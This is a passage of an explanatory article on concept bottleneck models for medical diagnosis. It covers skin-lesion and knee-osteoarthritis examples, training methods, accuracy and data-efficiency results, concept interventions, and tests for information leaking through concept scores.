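# Concept bottleneck models for medical diagnosis: accuracy, faithfulness and the choice of clinical concepts

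## How a concept bottleneck ties a diagnosis to named clinical features

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) classifies an image in two steps. It first scores the image for a list of named features, or concepts, and then computes the answer from those scores alone. In medicine, the concepts are signs that a clinician would look for, such as a bone spur on a knee X-ray or a blue-whitish veil over a mole, and the answer is a diagnosis or a grade of severity. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) and tried it on knee X-rays and photographs of birds. It appeals to doctors because they can read the concept scores, change one they disagree with and see whether the diagnosis changes.

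Most medical image classifiers do not tie a diagnosis to named clinical features. They are black-box models, deep neural networks that turn pixels into a label through many unnamed intermediate numbers. Developers usually explain such a network after training it, using a separate method that typically produces a heat map, a coloured overlay on the regions of the image that contributed most to the output. Ablation CAM finds these regions by removing parts of the network in turn and measuring the effect on the prediction, while Eigen CAM extracts the dominant patterns in the network's internal feature maps. In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026) at the US Food and Drug Administration compared the two methods on a network that detects lesions in synthetic mammograms. When they changed the simulated X-ray dose or rotated the image, the heat maps changed noticeably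 although the network's accuracy held steady.

Even a stable heat map marks only a region of the image, not the feature in it that the network used. If the middle of a mole is highlighted, the network could be responding to colour, texture or glare from the lens. The heat map also comes from a separate calculation, so it may not match what the network did. In *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis*, a survey of more than 200 papers, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024) give this possible mismatch as a main reason for building models that are explainable by design. Researchers can also search a trained network's internal activity for traces of a concept, such as "narrow joint space". But as Koh and colleagues point out, finding the trace does not show how to alter that concept alone, so it is hard to test whether the prediction depends on it.

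### The concept predictor and the label predictor

A CBM has two parts. The concept predictor, g, turns an image x into k concept scores. The label predictor, f, turns those k scores into a diagnosis, so that the whole model is

prediction = f(g(x)).

The concept predictor is normally a deep network, as opaque as any other. The label predictor is small, often just a weighted sum. The arrangement is a bottleneck because so few numbers pass from the first to the second. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000 numbers, but in a model with ten concepts the label predictor receives only ten, one for each concept.

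A concept bottleneck model (CBM) must compute the diagnosis from the concept scores alone. If a network instead predicts the concepts and the diagnosis separately from the same image, changing a concept does not change the diagnosis. If the label predictor receives both the concepts and the image, the image can supply the same information as the concepts, so nobody can isolate the effect of one concept. In a CBM, replacing a concept score and recomputing the diagnosis shows exactly how that score affected the result. This replacement is called an intervention, but it changes only a number in the model and does not test cause and effect in the patient. Koh and colleagues give the hypothetical example of swelling that accompanies arthritis without causing it. Correcting the swelling score could still improve the prediction, though reducing the swelling would not cure the arthritis.

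Training requires examples labelled with both concepts and a diagnosis. Developers can train the diagnosis predictor f on the true concept values or on the imperfect scores from the concept predictor g, or they can train f and g together. Joint training minimises the diagnosis error plus λ times the concept error, where developers choose λ. As λ approaches zero, the concept labels stop affecting training and the model becomes a black box, because the architecture alone does not ensure that each concept score measures the clinical feature it is named after.

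### A skin lesion worked by hand

An invented model for melanoma uses three concepts, each scored from 0 (absent) to 1 (clearly present). The label predictor multiplies each score by a weight learned in training, adds the products to a constant of −2.0, and converts the total s into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−s). The calculation for one lesion is as follows.

| | Score | Weight | Contribution | Contribution after correction |
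|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-whitish veil | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Atypical pigment network | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Irregular streaks | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Constant | | | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Total s | | | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Probability of melanoma | | | 0.71 | 0.29 |

The model gives a 71 per cent probability of melanoma, and 62 per cent of the evidence in favour (1.8 out of 2.9) comes from the veil. A dermatologist looks at the picture and decides that the bluish haze is a reflection, so she sets the veil score to 0. The total drops by 1.8 and the probability falls to 29 per cent, which shows her that the model would not have favoured melanoma for this lesion without the veil.

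If f is linear, these contributions are exact. If f is a small neural network, they no longer add up exactly, though she can still correct a score and recompute. In both cases, the table explains only the second step. It shows that f used a score of 0.9 for "veil", but not how g computed that score.

### Checklists, attribute classifiers and the networks that beat them

Dermatologists were adding up weighted clinical features on paper long before concept bottleneck models existed. One method is the seven-point checklist for dermoscopy, the examination of skin through a lighted magnifier. The doctor acts as the concept predictor, and the checklist is a linear label predictor with whole-number weights. As *Dermoscopy of Melanoma and Non-melanoma Skin Cancers* (Kato, Horimoto and colleagues, 2019) describes it, an atypical pigment network, a blue-whitish veil and an atypical vascular pattern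 score 2 points each. Irregular dots or globules, irregular streaks, irregular blotches and signs of regression score 1 each, and a lesion with 3 points or more is suspicious enough to cut out. The invented lesion, counted as having a veil and an atypical network but no streaks, scores 4. Without the veil it would score 2, which is below the threshold.

Kittler (2021), in *Evolution of the Clinical, Dermoscopic and Pathologic Diagnosis of Melanoma*, traces these lists to the ABCD criteria of the mid-1980s (asymmetry, border irregularity, colour variegation, diameter over 6 mm) and the Glasgow seven-point checklist, both of which came from the judgement of expert clinicians rather than statistical evidence. The diameter criterion was a problem because every melanoma presumably starts out smaller than 6 mm. Kato and colleagues note that nodular melanomas often lack the well-known signs altogether.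 A CBM whose concepts are the standard signs has the same weakness, because even a perfect concept predictor will correctly mark them all absent in a tumour that shows none of them.

The same two-step scheme appeared in computer vision in 2009, with attributes in place of clinical signs. Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, trained 65 classifiers for describable traits such as "moustache", "round face" and "eyeglasses", and a final classifier that compared the scores of two photographs to decide whether they showed the same person. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a benchmark of 6,000 pairs, the attributes alone reached 83.62 per cent accuracy and cut the error of the best earlier method by about 24 per cent. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, used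 85 attributes to recognise animals for which their system had no training images. The system learned the attributes from other species and needed only a description of each new animal.

End-to-end networks, which learn every step from pixel to answer from data, soon outperformed these systems. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) reached 99.63 per cent on the same face benchmark, slightly above the 99.20 per cent that Kumar's team had measured for people. Data and features both contributed much to this improvement. FaceNet trained on 200 million images, according to *Dataset Cleaning* (2020), and a deep network builds its own features, whereas each of the 2009 attribute classifiers chose at most six low-level measurements from a hand-designed set of colours, edges and gradients. The attribute vocabulary also limited the earlier system. Kumar and colleagues remarked that many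 cues to a person's identity are hard to describe concisely, and they improved their result to 85.29 per cent by adding classifiers for resemblance to particular reference faces. Dermatology followed in 2017, when a network trained on 129,450 skin images became the first to match dermatologists, according to *The Possibility of Deep Learning-Based, Computer-Aided Skin Tumor Classifiers*.

The 2009 systems had both a bottleneck and weak features, so the fact that other models outperformed them could not show which of the two lowered accuracy. This history nevertheless left the impression that named concepts lower accuracy. In 2020, Koh's team separated the two factors by taking a modern network, resizing one of its layers to have one unit per concept, and training that layer to match the concept labels. This made the concept predictor as powerful as the black box it was compared with.

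### Where concept scores come from

The direct way to obtain a concept predictor is concept supervision, in which people mark each training image for the presence or degree of each concept, and g learns to reproduce the marks. For faces, Kumar's team needed at least 65,000 labels and collected over 125,000 from online workers in a month, for less than $5,000. Anyone can spot a moustache, but identifying irregular streaks in a mole takes a dermatologist, and *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust* lists the need for detailed annotation as one of the two key difficulties of medical CBMs. Koh and colleagues argue that asking a doctor to note a few extra things about an existing image may cost less than adding a new training case, which may require an invasive procedure on another patient.

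The other way to score concepts uses no concept labels. It relies on an image-text model, which maps images and text to vectors in the same space. The best known is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. In each batch of N images and their captions, training pulls the vectors of the N true pairs together and pushes those of the N² − N false pairs apart. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, measures how close they are. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A mole's score for a blue-whitish veil is the cosine similarity between the vector for its picture and the vector for a phrase such as "a skin lesion with a blue-whitish veil". Adding a concept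 requires only one new phrase. LaBo, a system whose concepts come from a language model, scores them this way.

This approach gives less control over what the score means, because the score depends on wording. Radford's team gained 1.3 per cent in accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs, by writing "A photo of a" before each class name, and a bare word like "crane" could mean the bird or the machine. CLIP also did poorly at detecting tumours in lymph-node images when it was given only class names. Medical versions narrow that gap. MONET, which the University of Washington's Allen School describes in *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* (2024), links skin images to medical terms. It learned from 105,550 image-text pairs from PubMed and textbooks, according to *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models*. *Artificial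 Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* reports that dermatologists checked MONET's concept annotations, and that these beat the output of models trained on labelled concepts, even though MONET uses no concept labels. Still, captions describe whole pictures. If "veil" appears mostly in captions of melanomas, an image could score high for a veil because it resembles a melanoma in general, and the score would then reflect the diagnosis it is supposed to explain.

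### Baselines, scarce labels and unfamiliar hospitals

A claim that a CBM gains or loses accuracy needs a baseline, usually a linear probe. This is a linear classifier trained to predict the diagnosis directly from the internal features of a trained, frozen network. When a CBM and a linear probe share the same frozen image encoder, the main difference is that the CBM's intermediate values are tied to named clinical features.

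Results also depend on how many labelled images each model gets. A k-shot classifier has k labelled examples per class, so a 4-shot melanoma classifier would see four melanomas and four benign moles. Words may help most when k is small. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP, given class names and no labelled images, matched on average a 4-shot linear probe on the same features. They argue that a sentence specifies a concept directly, whereas a single picture contains many things and the learner has to guess which one matters. The number of labelled examples per class that a probe needed to match CLIP varied across datasets from less than one to 184, with a median of 5.4, and most of the datasets were not medical.

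A third condition is domain shift, where the test data differ from the training data, for example because they come from another hospital, scanner or patient group. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centres. Models trained on scans from one manufacturer or protocol had an AUC 0.05 lower on average when tested on scans from another. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect).

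Concepts might reduce such losses. In an artificial test, Koh's team pasted each of 200 bird species onto its own type of background for training, then reshuffled the backgrounds for testing. The black-box network misclassified 63 per cent of the test birds, and the CBMs misclassified 48 to 50 per cent. Several species share a concept like "black wing", so it appeared against many backgrounds in training and the CBMs were less likely to tie it to one. Koh's team warn that an arbitrary set of concepts would not give the same benefit.

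### Relevant, grounded, plausible, faithful

People may mean any of four things when they call a model's explanation "good", and the veil in the worked example can be good in some of these senses but not others.

Researchers can use patient data to determine whether a concept is medically relevant to a disease, without any model. For example, *Incorporating Colour Information for Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Melanoma from Dermoscopy Images* reports that in the study behind the ABCD rule of dermoscopy, 96 per cent of melanomas were asymmetric about both axes, compared with 24 per cent of benign lesions.

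Grounding means that a score tracks what is visible in the image, so the veil score should go up when a veil is visible and stay down when none is. The usual check compares g's scores with expert labels on held-out images. This can mislead, because if veils and some artefact occur together in both the training and held-out images, a score that tracks the artefact will look accurate.

An explanation is plausible if a clinician finds it sensible. CBMs have a large advantage in plausibility because their builders choose the concepts, and a list of textbook signs looks sensible whatever values the model assigns to them. Studies cited in the two-step paper found that people generally prefer concept explanations to heat maps. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the prediction depends on, and people's preference for it is not evidence of that. Lago and colleagues describe ways to test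 faithfulness. One is to remove the feature that the explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes more than it does when other features are removed. Another is to scramble the network's learned weights. If the explanation stays the same, it cannot have reflected what the network learned.

In a CBM, the step from concept scores to diagnosis is faithful by construction, but the step from image to scores is not guaranteed to be. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes two ways the image-to-scores step goes wrong in most designs. The model can detect a concept inaccurately, or the score can contain predictive information that the concept's name does not cover, which researchers call leakage.

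Suppose surgeons at one hospital circle suspicious moles in purple ink before photographing them, and g has learned to raise the veil score when ink is present. The model then correctly classifies a melanoma that has both a real veil and a purple circle, and lists the veil as the main reason. The dermatologist can see the veil and agrees. The explanation is plausible but unfaithful, because the veil score would drop sharply if the ink were erased from the photograph but stay high if the veil were erased.

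Lago and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which an explanation is accurate but no radiologist would find it sensible. A classifier separates sick from healthy patients by using patient information in the background of the image, and its heat map highlights that background, far from the tumour. A hospital that kept only the explanations its radiologists found sensible would discard this heat map and keep using the broken classifier.

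## Grading knee arthritis from ten radiologist-scored features

In 2020, Koh and colleagues chose grading knee osteoarthritis as the medical test of their design. In this disease, cartilage wears away and the surrounding bone changes shape. Radiologists use features on an X-ray, such as bone spurs and the width of the gap between the bones, to assign a Kellgren-Lawrence grade from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). The label is therefore close to a summary of the concepts, and a model that scores those features well should lose little accuracy by ignoring the rest of the image. This makes the task favourable for a CBM, but a weaker guide to diseases whose textbook signs miss some cases, such as nodular melanoma.

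### How the features define the grade

Kohn, Sassoon and Fernando (2016), in *Classifications in Brief*, give the description of the grades that is now usual.

| Grade | Bone spurs (osteophytes) | Joint space narrowing | Sclerosis (hardened bone under the cartilage) | Deformed bone ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | None | None |
| 1 | Possible | Doubtful | | |
| 2 | Definite | Possible | | |
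| 3 | Moderate | Definite | Some | Possible |
| 4 | Large | Marked | Severe | Definite |

The scale is defined less precisely than this table suggests. In their original 1957 paper, Kellgren and Lawrence listed the features of osteoarthritis but never stated which ones belonged to which grade. Later researchers assigned features to grades in different ways, and Kohn and colleagues cite a review that found five descriptions in use. When two trained readers applied all five to the knees of 3,071 people, the original description agreed only moderately with the other four (a weighted kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

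The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study that followed people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 data points from 4,172 patients. Each data point is one knee at one of five visits over four years. They split the data by patient, so nobody appeared in both the training set (21,340 data points) and the test set (11,320).

Radiologists in the study had scored 18 features besides the grade. Koh's team dropped eight of them, including cysts and worn-away bone, because each was absent from at least 95 per cent of the training images. That left too few positive examples to learn from, and keeping them in the bottleneck made the predicted grades worse. Of the remaining ten features, four are scores for bone spurs and four for sclerosis, one each for the inner and outer sides of the thigh bone and of the shin bone. The other two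 are scores for joint space narrowing in the inner and outer halves of the joint.

Some of these labels were filled in without a radiologist's reading. Radiologists scored joint space narrowing for every patient, but they scored the other features only for patients who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit. Koh and colleagues followed earlier researchers and set the missing scores to zero. The features then could not separate most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees, so the team merged those two grades and renumbered the scale from 0 to 3. For the patients with filled-in zeros, eight of the ten concept labels follow from the grade, whereas a radiologist would determine the grade from the features. This probably makes the concepts look somewhat more predictive of the grade than they would if a radiologist had scored every knee.

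### Independent, sequential and joint training

Here xᵢ is the i-th X-ray, cᵢ is its ten concept labels and yᵢ is its grade. For the knees, L_Y is the squared error in the grade and L_C is the squared error summed over the ten concepts. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of fitting the concept predictor g and the label predictor f.

- Independent training fits g by minimising Σ L_C(g(xᵢ), cᵢ) and, separately, fits f by minimising Σ L_Y(f(cᵢ), yᵢ). Here f learns from the radiologists' scores, but on a new patient it receives the scores that g predicts.
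- Sequential training fits g in the same way, then holds it fixed and fits f by minimising Σ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ). This lets f adjust to the errors that g tends to make.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising Σ [L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ L_C(g(xᵢ), cᵢ)]. An error in the grade can now change g as well as f, so a concept score may move away from the radiologist's score if that improves the grade.

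The number λ sets the penalty for such movement. When λ is near zero, the model is a black box, and when λ is very large, joint training is close to sequential training. Koh's team tried several values and chose the one that gave the most accurate labels while keeping concept accuracy high, which was 1 for the knees and 0.01 for the birds. The two values can't be compared directly because the bird model has 112 yes-or-no concepts and uses a different error function.

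The concept predictor was a ResNet-18, an image network already trained on everyday photographs, with its last 12 convolutional layers retrained on the knee X-rays. The label predictor was a small three-layer network rather than a weighted sum.

### Accuracy on knees and on birds

The "standard" model in the next table is the black-box baseline. It has the same layers as the CBM, including the narrow ten-unit layer, but was trained only on grades. The "multitask" model predicts the concepts and the grade in parallel from the image.

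| Model | Knee grade error | Knee concept error | Bird species error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% |
| Sequential CBM | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% |
| Joint CBM | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% |
| Standard | 0.441 | 0.680 (linear probe) | 17.5% |
| Multitask | 0.425 | | 16.2% |

The knee errors are root mean square errors (RMSE), which give extra weight to large mistakes. On a scale from 0 to 3, an RMSE of 0.418 is a little under half a grade. The sequential and joint CBMs had about 5 per cent less error than the standard model, a difference larger than the variation between repeated training runs. The independent CBM varied more from run to run, and its result overlaps with the standard model's. Removing the ten-unit layer from the standard model barely changed its RMSE (0.443), so the narrow layer did not explain its higher error.

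The multitask model has no bottleneck, yet it closed 0.016 of the 0.023 gap between the standard model and the best CBMs. Most of the improvement could therefore come from the extra labels rather than from making the model predict the grade from the concepts. On the knee data, the CBMs kept that benefit and also let a user correct the concepts, which the multitask model does not allow.

To test whether a black box learns the same features on its own, Koh and colleagues trained linear probes to predict each concept from the standard model's internal activations. They probed the output of every block and kept the best result. The average concept error was 0.68, against about 0.53 for the CBMs. The team had rescaled every concept to the same spread, so these errors are in standard deviations, and always guessing the average would give an error of about 1. The probes' predictions had a correlation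 of 0.72 with the radiologists' scores, against 0.84 for the CBMs. Probes on a self-explaining neural network, which learns its own supposedly interpretable features without concept labels, did no better (0.68). A linear probe finds only information that a weighted sum can extract, so the black box may encode more about bone spurs than the probe recovered. Even so, a developer who wants accurate spur scores does better to train the model to predict them.

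The results were less favourable for bird identification, which used 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape as concepts. All three CBMs were less accurate than the standard model, by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by more than 6 with the other two training methods. The concept predictor got only about 3 per cent of the attributes wrong, but that is nearly four mistakes per photograph, and similar species may differ in only a few attributes.

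The bird labels also had a weakness that the knee labels lacked. Online workers without birding expertise marked the attributes and often disagreed, so Koh's team took a majority vote within each species and gave every bird of that species the same attributes. A crow whose wings are out of view is still labeled "black wings", and g has to predict that label from something else in the picture. Joint training probably lost the least accuracy because it lets the scores depart from these labels when that helps identify the species. This also allows leakage, which other researchers later tested for in these knee and bird models.

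### The same accuracy from a quarter of the X-rays

The knee CBM's largest advantage was that it needed less data. When Koh and colleagues retrained the models on random subsets of the data, the sequential CBM trained on about 25 per cent of the X-rays graded knees about as well as the standard model trained on all of them. The CBMs had no comparable advantage on the bird photographs. The joint CBM did slightly better than the standard model when trained on few photographs, but the sequential and independent CBMs did worse at every training set size.

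Each X-ray in the CBM's training set has eleven labels (ten concepts and a grade), so a quarter of the images still supplies 2.75 times as many labels as the standard model got from the full set. Extra labels may still be cheaper than extra patients, as Koh's team argue, but not for a hospital with plenty of graded X-rays in its archive and too little radiologist time.

The quarter-sized subsets also included more than a quarter of the patients. The training set has nearly nine images per patient, because the study imaged both knees at up to five visits. If every patient had the same number of images, a random quarter of the images would still include at least one from about 92 per cent of the patients. The experiment therefore shows that the CBM could do without many repeat images of the same people. It does not show whether the CBM could learn as well from a quarter of the patients, which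 would be harder and closer to the situation of a hospital with a small collection.

### Correcting a concept score

For the knees, Koh and colleagues carried out interventions as follows.

1. On a separate validation set, they replaced one concept at a time with its stored label and measured how much the predicted grades improved. They then ranked the ten concepts by that improvement.
2. For each test X-ray, g predicted ten concept scores and f computed a grade from them.
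3. They replaced the score of the top-ranked concept with its stored label, left the other nine scores alone and ran f again to get a new grade.
4. They did the same with the top two concepts, then the top three, and so on until they had replaced all ten.

Correcting two concepts cut the grade error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, a far bigger improvement than any choice of training method gave. A program called an oracle made the corrections by looking up the labels stored in the dataset, so no radiologist reviewed the model's output to decide what to change. Experiments with clinicians came later.

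Unlike a doctor, the oracle is always correct by the dataset's standard, and its answers come from the same study that supplied the grades. For patients with filled-in zeros, most of its answers follow from the grade, so "correcting" a spur score to zero gives the model information about the label. Most of the stored concept scores came from a single radiologist, while two radiologists read each grade and a third settled certain disagreements. Koh and colleagues see this as somewhat promising for real use, because one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but they add that only careful studies with people could show whether it would.

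How well corrections work depends on how the CBM was trained. The independent CBM was the most accurate of the three with all ten concepts corrected, although it was slightly less accurate than the others with none corrected. Its label predictor had learned from true concept values, so it handles those best. The other two label predictors had learned from g's predictions, so true values are unfamiliar input.

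With λ set to 0.01, the knee model failed the test because replacing its concept scores with the true ones slightly increased the grade error. A doctor who corrected the model's concept scores would therefore, on average, make its grades slightly less accurate. The concept labels had so little weight in training that the unit named "bone spur" no longer matched what radiologists mean by the term, and f had learned to use whatever the unit did measure.

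Good concept accuracy does not guarantee useful corrections. When Koh's team replaced the three-layer label predictor with a single linear layer, grade and concept accuracy stayed about the same, but corrections helped less, and the team could not explain why. This is inconvenient for medical use because a linear label predictor is the easiest kind to interpret.

Corrections also reduced the bird model's error, though it took several to make a large difference. One reason is that Koh's team picked attributes at random instead of ranking them first. Another is that f, in the sequential and joint bird models, receives an unbounded score for each attribute rather than a probability, so there is no obvious value for "true". The team used the 95th percentile of the training scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent". Passing probabilities to f made corrections more effective but raised the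 joint model's error without corrections from 19.9 to 22.4 per cent.

A fixed order of questions wastes some of them, because the concept that matters most on average may already be obvious in a particular X-ray. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, chose the next concept to ask about separately for each image. Their method gives every concept a score that rises with the model's uncertainty about it and with its expected effect on the predicted label, and falls with the cost of asking. It then requests the highest-scoring concept, updates the prediction and repeats. With five questions it was 5 to 10 per cent more accurate than competing methods on birds, chest X-rays and the knee data. The answers again came from stored labels. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) reports that the results of such selection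 rules vary considerably with the training method, the cost of asking and the data, so a rule that works on birds needs testing again before clinical use.

### When a few clean concepts save data

To understand why the knee CBM beat the standard model, Koh and colleagues analysed a simpler case in which every step is linear. The input x has d numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The k concepts are weighted sums of those inputs plus noise with variance σ_C², and the label is a weighted sum of the concepts plus noise with variance σ_Y². The standard model estimates the label directly from x by least squares. The independent CBM uses least squares twice, once to estimate the concepts from x and once to estimate the label from the concepts.

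Even a perfect model cannot predict the noise, so the comparison uses excess error, the amount by which a model's mean squared error exceeds that of the best possible predictor. In least squares, excess error grows with the number of weights to estimate and the noise in the target, and it is inversely proportional to the number of training examples, n.

- The standard model estimates d weights from a target that contains both kinds of noise. For large n, its excess error is about d(σ_C² + σ_Y²)/n.
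- The CBM's second step estimates only k weights, and only the label noise affects it, which adds at most kσ_Y²/n. The first step works with all d inputs but only the concept noise, and adds dσ_C²/n.

Dividing the second total by the first gives the bound:

excess error of the CBM / excess error of the standard model ≤ ((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

Suppose there is one concept for every hundred inputs (k/d = 0.01), the label noise is 1 and the concept noise is 0.1. The bound is then (0.01 + 0.1)/(1 + 0.1) = 0.10. The CBM has at most a tenth of the standard model's excess error, so it reaches the same excess error with about a tenth of the examples. Other values give smaller reductions.

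| k/d | Label noise σ_Y² | Concept noise σ_C² | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.91 |

A CBM therefore saves the most data when it has few concepts and they are much less noisy than the label. Once there are few concepts, their noise matters more than their number. With the values in the first row, cutting the number of concepts almost to zero would lower the bound only from 0.10 to 0.09, whereas halving the concept noise would lower it to 0.06. A developer in that position should spend money on more careful labelling before shortening the list.

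The formula rests on strong assumptions. It holds for linear models with a very large number of examples, and it assumes the setting is well specified, meaning that x affects the label only through the listed concepts. If there are also no more concepts than inputs, the bound never exceeds 1, so a CBM would never do worse than the standard model, but the bird CBMs did. The formula also assumes that any noise in a concept carries through to the label, so it doesn't cover a radiologist's slip that changes the recorded spur score but not the grade.

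Other theoretical work appears to reach the opposite conclusion. In *Bayesian Generalization Error in Linear Neural Networks with Concept Bottleneck Structure*, Hayashi and Sawada (2023) studied joint training in a linear network using Bayesian inference. They found an expected error of about (M + N)K/2n for N inputs, K concepts and M outputs. With 1,000 inputs, ten concepts and one output, this is 5,005/n, compared with 500/n from the corresponding formula for a network without concept labels. In *Upper Bound of Bayesian Generalization Error in Partial Concept Bottleneck Model (CBM)* (2024), they state that the bottleneck reduces generalisation and prove that leaving some of the middle units free of concept labels lowers the error. Much of the conflict arises because their 2023 error covers the predicted concepts as well as the label, while Koh and colleagues count only the label. In the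 example above, the 2023 
measure therefore covers eleven quantities for the CBM and one for the ordinary network.

Readers also probably don't score single knee features more consistently than the overall grade. Kohn and colleagues cite a study in which three readers agreed less on the features than on the grade. Their intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.81 for the grade, 0.63 to 0.75 for bone spurs at different sites, and 0.62 and 0.47 for narrowing of the inner and outer joint space. Koh's CBM still needed less data. Perhaps the Osteoarthritis Initiative's readers were more consistent than these three, or perhaps the linear formula leaves out something that matters in deep networks.

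A more recent system, *Knee-xRAI* (Irfan, Khatim and colleagues, 2026), was trained on X-rays from the same initiative but with far fewer concept labels, since two orthopaedic specialists labelled the features on only 400 to 500 images. The software measured joint space well but was poor at the rest. Its agreement with the specialists on bone spurs averaged a kappa of 0.38, and its AUC for sclerosis was 0.61, not far above chance. A classifier that used only the software's 50 measurements reached a kappa of 0.63 with the true grade, and a second model that was also given the X-ray itself reached 0.84. The researchers attribute the gap to how little the measurements capture rather than to any inherent loss of accuracy from interpretability. These figures are not directly comparable with Koh's, because Koh's team merged grade 1 with grade 0 while Irfan's team kept all five grades. Grade 1 was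 the hardest for Irfan's second model to recognise.

Irfan and colleagues deploy this second model, which is not a CBM because the image can affect the grade without passing through the features. They tested how much the model uses the features by setting groups of measurements to zero. Without the joint space measurements, it graded none of the grade 4 knees correctly, down from 88 per cent. A definite bone spur marks grade 2, but removing the spur measurements changed the model's kappa by less than 0.01, so the spur scores a clinician reads next to the grade had almost no effect on it.

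## Testing whether concept scores carry hidden information

A concept explanation can mislead when a score barely affects the diagnosis, as when the spur score has little effect on the grade. It can also mislead through leakage, where a score affects the diagnosis through information that the concept's name doesn't cover. High concept accuracy doesn't rule out leakage, because accuracy only measures whether each score falls on the right side of a threshold.

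### How "absent" can mean melanoma

Suppose a model scores two lesions for a blue-whitish veil, and neither has one. The benign mole scores 0.30 and the melanoma scores 0.35. A dermatologist correctly reads both scores as "absent". But if the label predictor multiplies the score by 100 and subtracts 32.5, the totals are −2.5 and 2.5, which the logistic function turns into melanoma probabilities of 8 and 92 per cent. The veil score separates the two lesions although neither has a veil. If the dermatologist then sets the melanoma's score to 0 to confirm that she sees no veil, the predicted probability of melanoma drops to practically zero and the model misses the cancer.

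Joint training rewards a model for encoding extra information about the diagnosis in its concept scores. The usual penalty for giving an absent concept a score of p is −ln(1 − p), so raising the melanoma's score from 0.30 to 0.35 adds 0.07 to the concept error. But it cuts the diagnosis error for each lesion from 0.69 (equivalent to a coin flip) to 0.08, so the total error falls even when λ, the weight on the concept error, is 1. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) trained models with a range of λ values and found that leakage fell as λ rose but never reached zero. When λ went above about 10, some models failed to learn the task and leakage rose again in others.

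Leakage also depends on how much information a score can hold. A yes-or-no label holds at most one bit, while a probability can hold much more. In these experiments, unbounded scores leaked more than probabilities. Concept embedding models can hold the most because they represent each concept by a whole vector of numbers. Parisini and colleagues cite an earlier result in which such a model was about as accurate at identifying birds after its developers removed up to 90 per cent of the concepts.

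Sequential training does not optimize the concept predictor to encode the diagnosis, but the concept scores can still carry information about it. When a lesion has no veil but looks malignant for other reasons, the concept predictor may give the veil a slightly higher score, and a label predictor trained on those scores can learn to use the difference.

Training encourages leakage most when the concepts leave out something the diagnosis needs. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the biopsy concepts record. A model trained to match real treatment decisions may therefore encode signs of spread in the tumour grade score. If a doctor then corrected the grade, the recommendation would change for reasons unrelated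 to tumour grade.

The researchers tested whether incomplete concept lists increase leakage by deleting concepts. On a collection of 6,498 skin images with 18 annotated features, the true features predicted whether a lesion was malignant with 99.9 per cent accuracy, which fell to 84.0 per cent when eight of them were removed. Across this and four other datasets, models with incomplete concept lists leaked more in 14 of 15 comparisons. Leakage also rose when the label predictor was too simple, in seven of nine comparisons where a linear predictor had to learn a non-linear rule. The label predictor that is easiest to interpret can therefore make the concept scores less trustworthy.

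All of this can happen even when an expert names the concepts. The name determines which labels the model trains on, but training rewards any score that reproduces those labels, whatever part of the image the score comes from. A list of textbook signs can also encourage leakage. If a CBM correctly marks every sign absent in a nodular melanoma and still flags the tumour, it must be using information other than the presence or absence of those signs.

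### The first tests, on knees and birds

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues looked for leakage in the knee model by shrinking its bottleneck to a single concept. One feature, such as a bone spur at one site, should not be enough to grade a knee well. They trained a model for each of the ten concepts and compared each one with a predictor that received only the radiologists' score for that concept. The table gives the errors in the predicted grade (RMSE).

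| Model | One concept (lowest to highest of ten) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint CBM | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential CBM | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent CBM | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Radiologists' scores | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With one concept, the joint CBM was far more accurate than a model could be using only the radiologists' score for that concept. The best single-concept version matched the black-box network from Koh and colleagues. The experiment used the same concept penalty weight, λ, as Koh and colleagues, so the leakage did not come from an unusually weak penalty.

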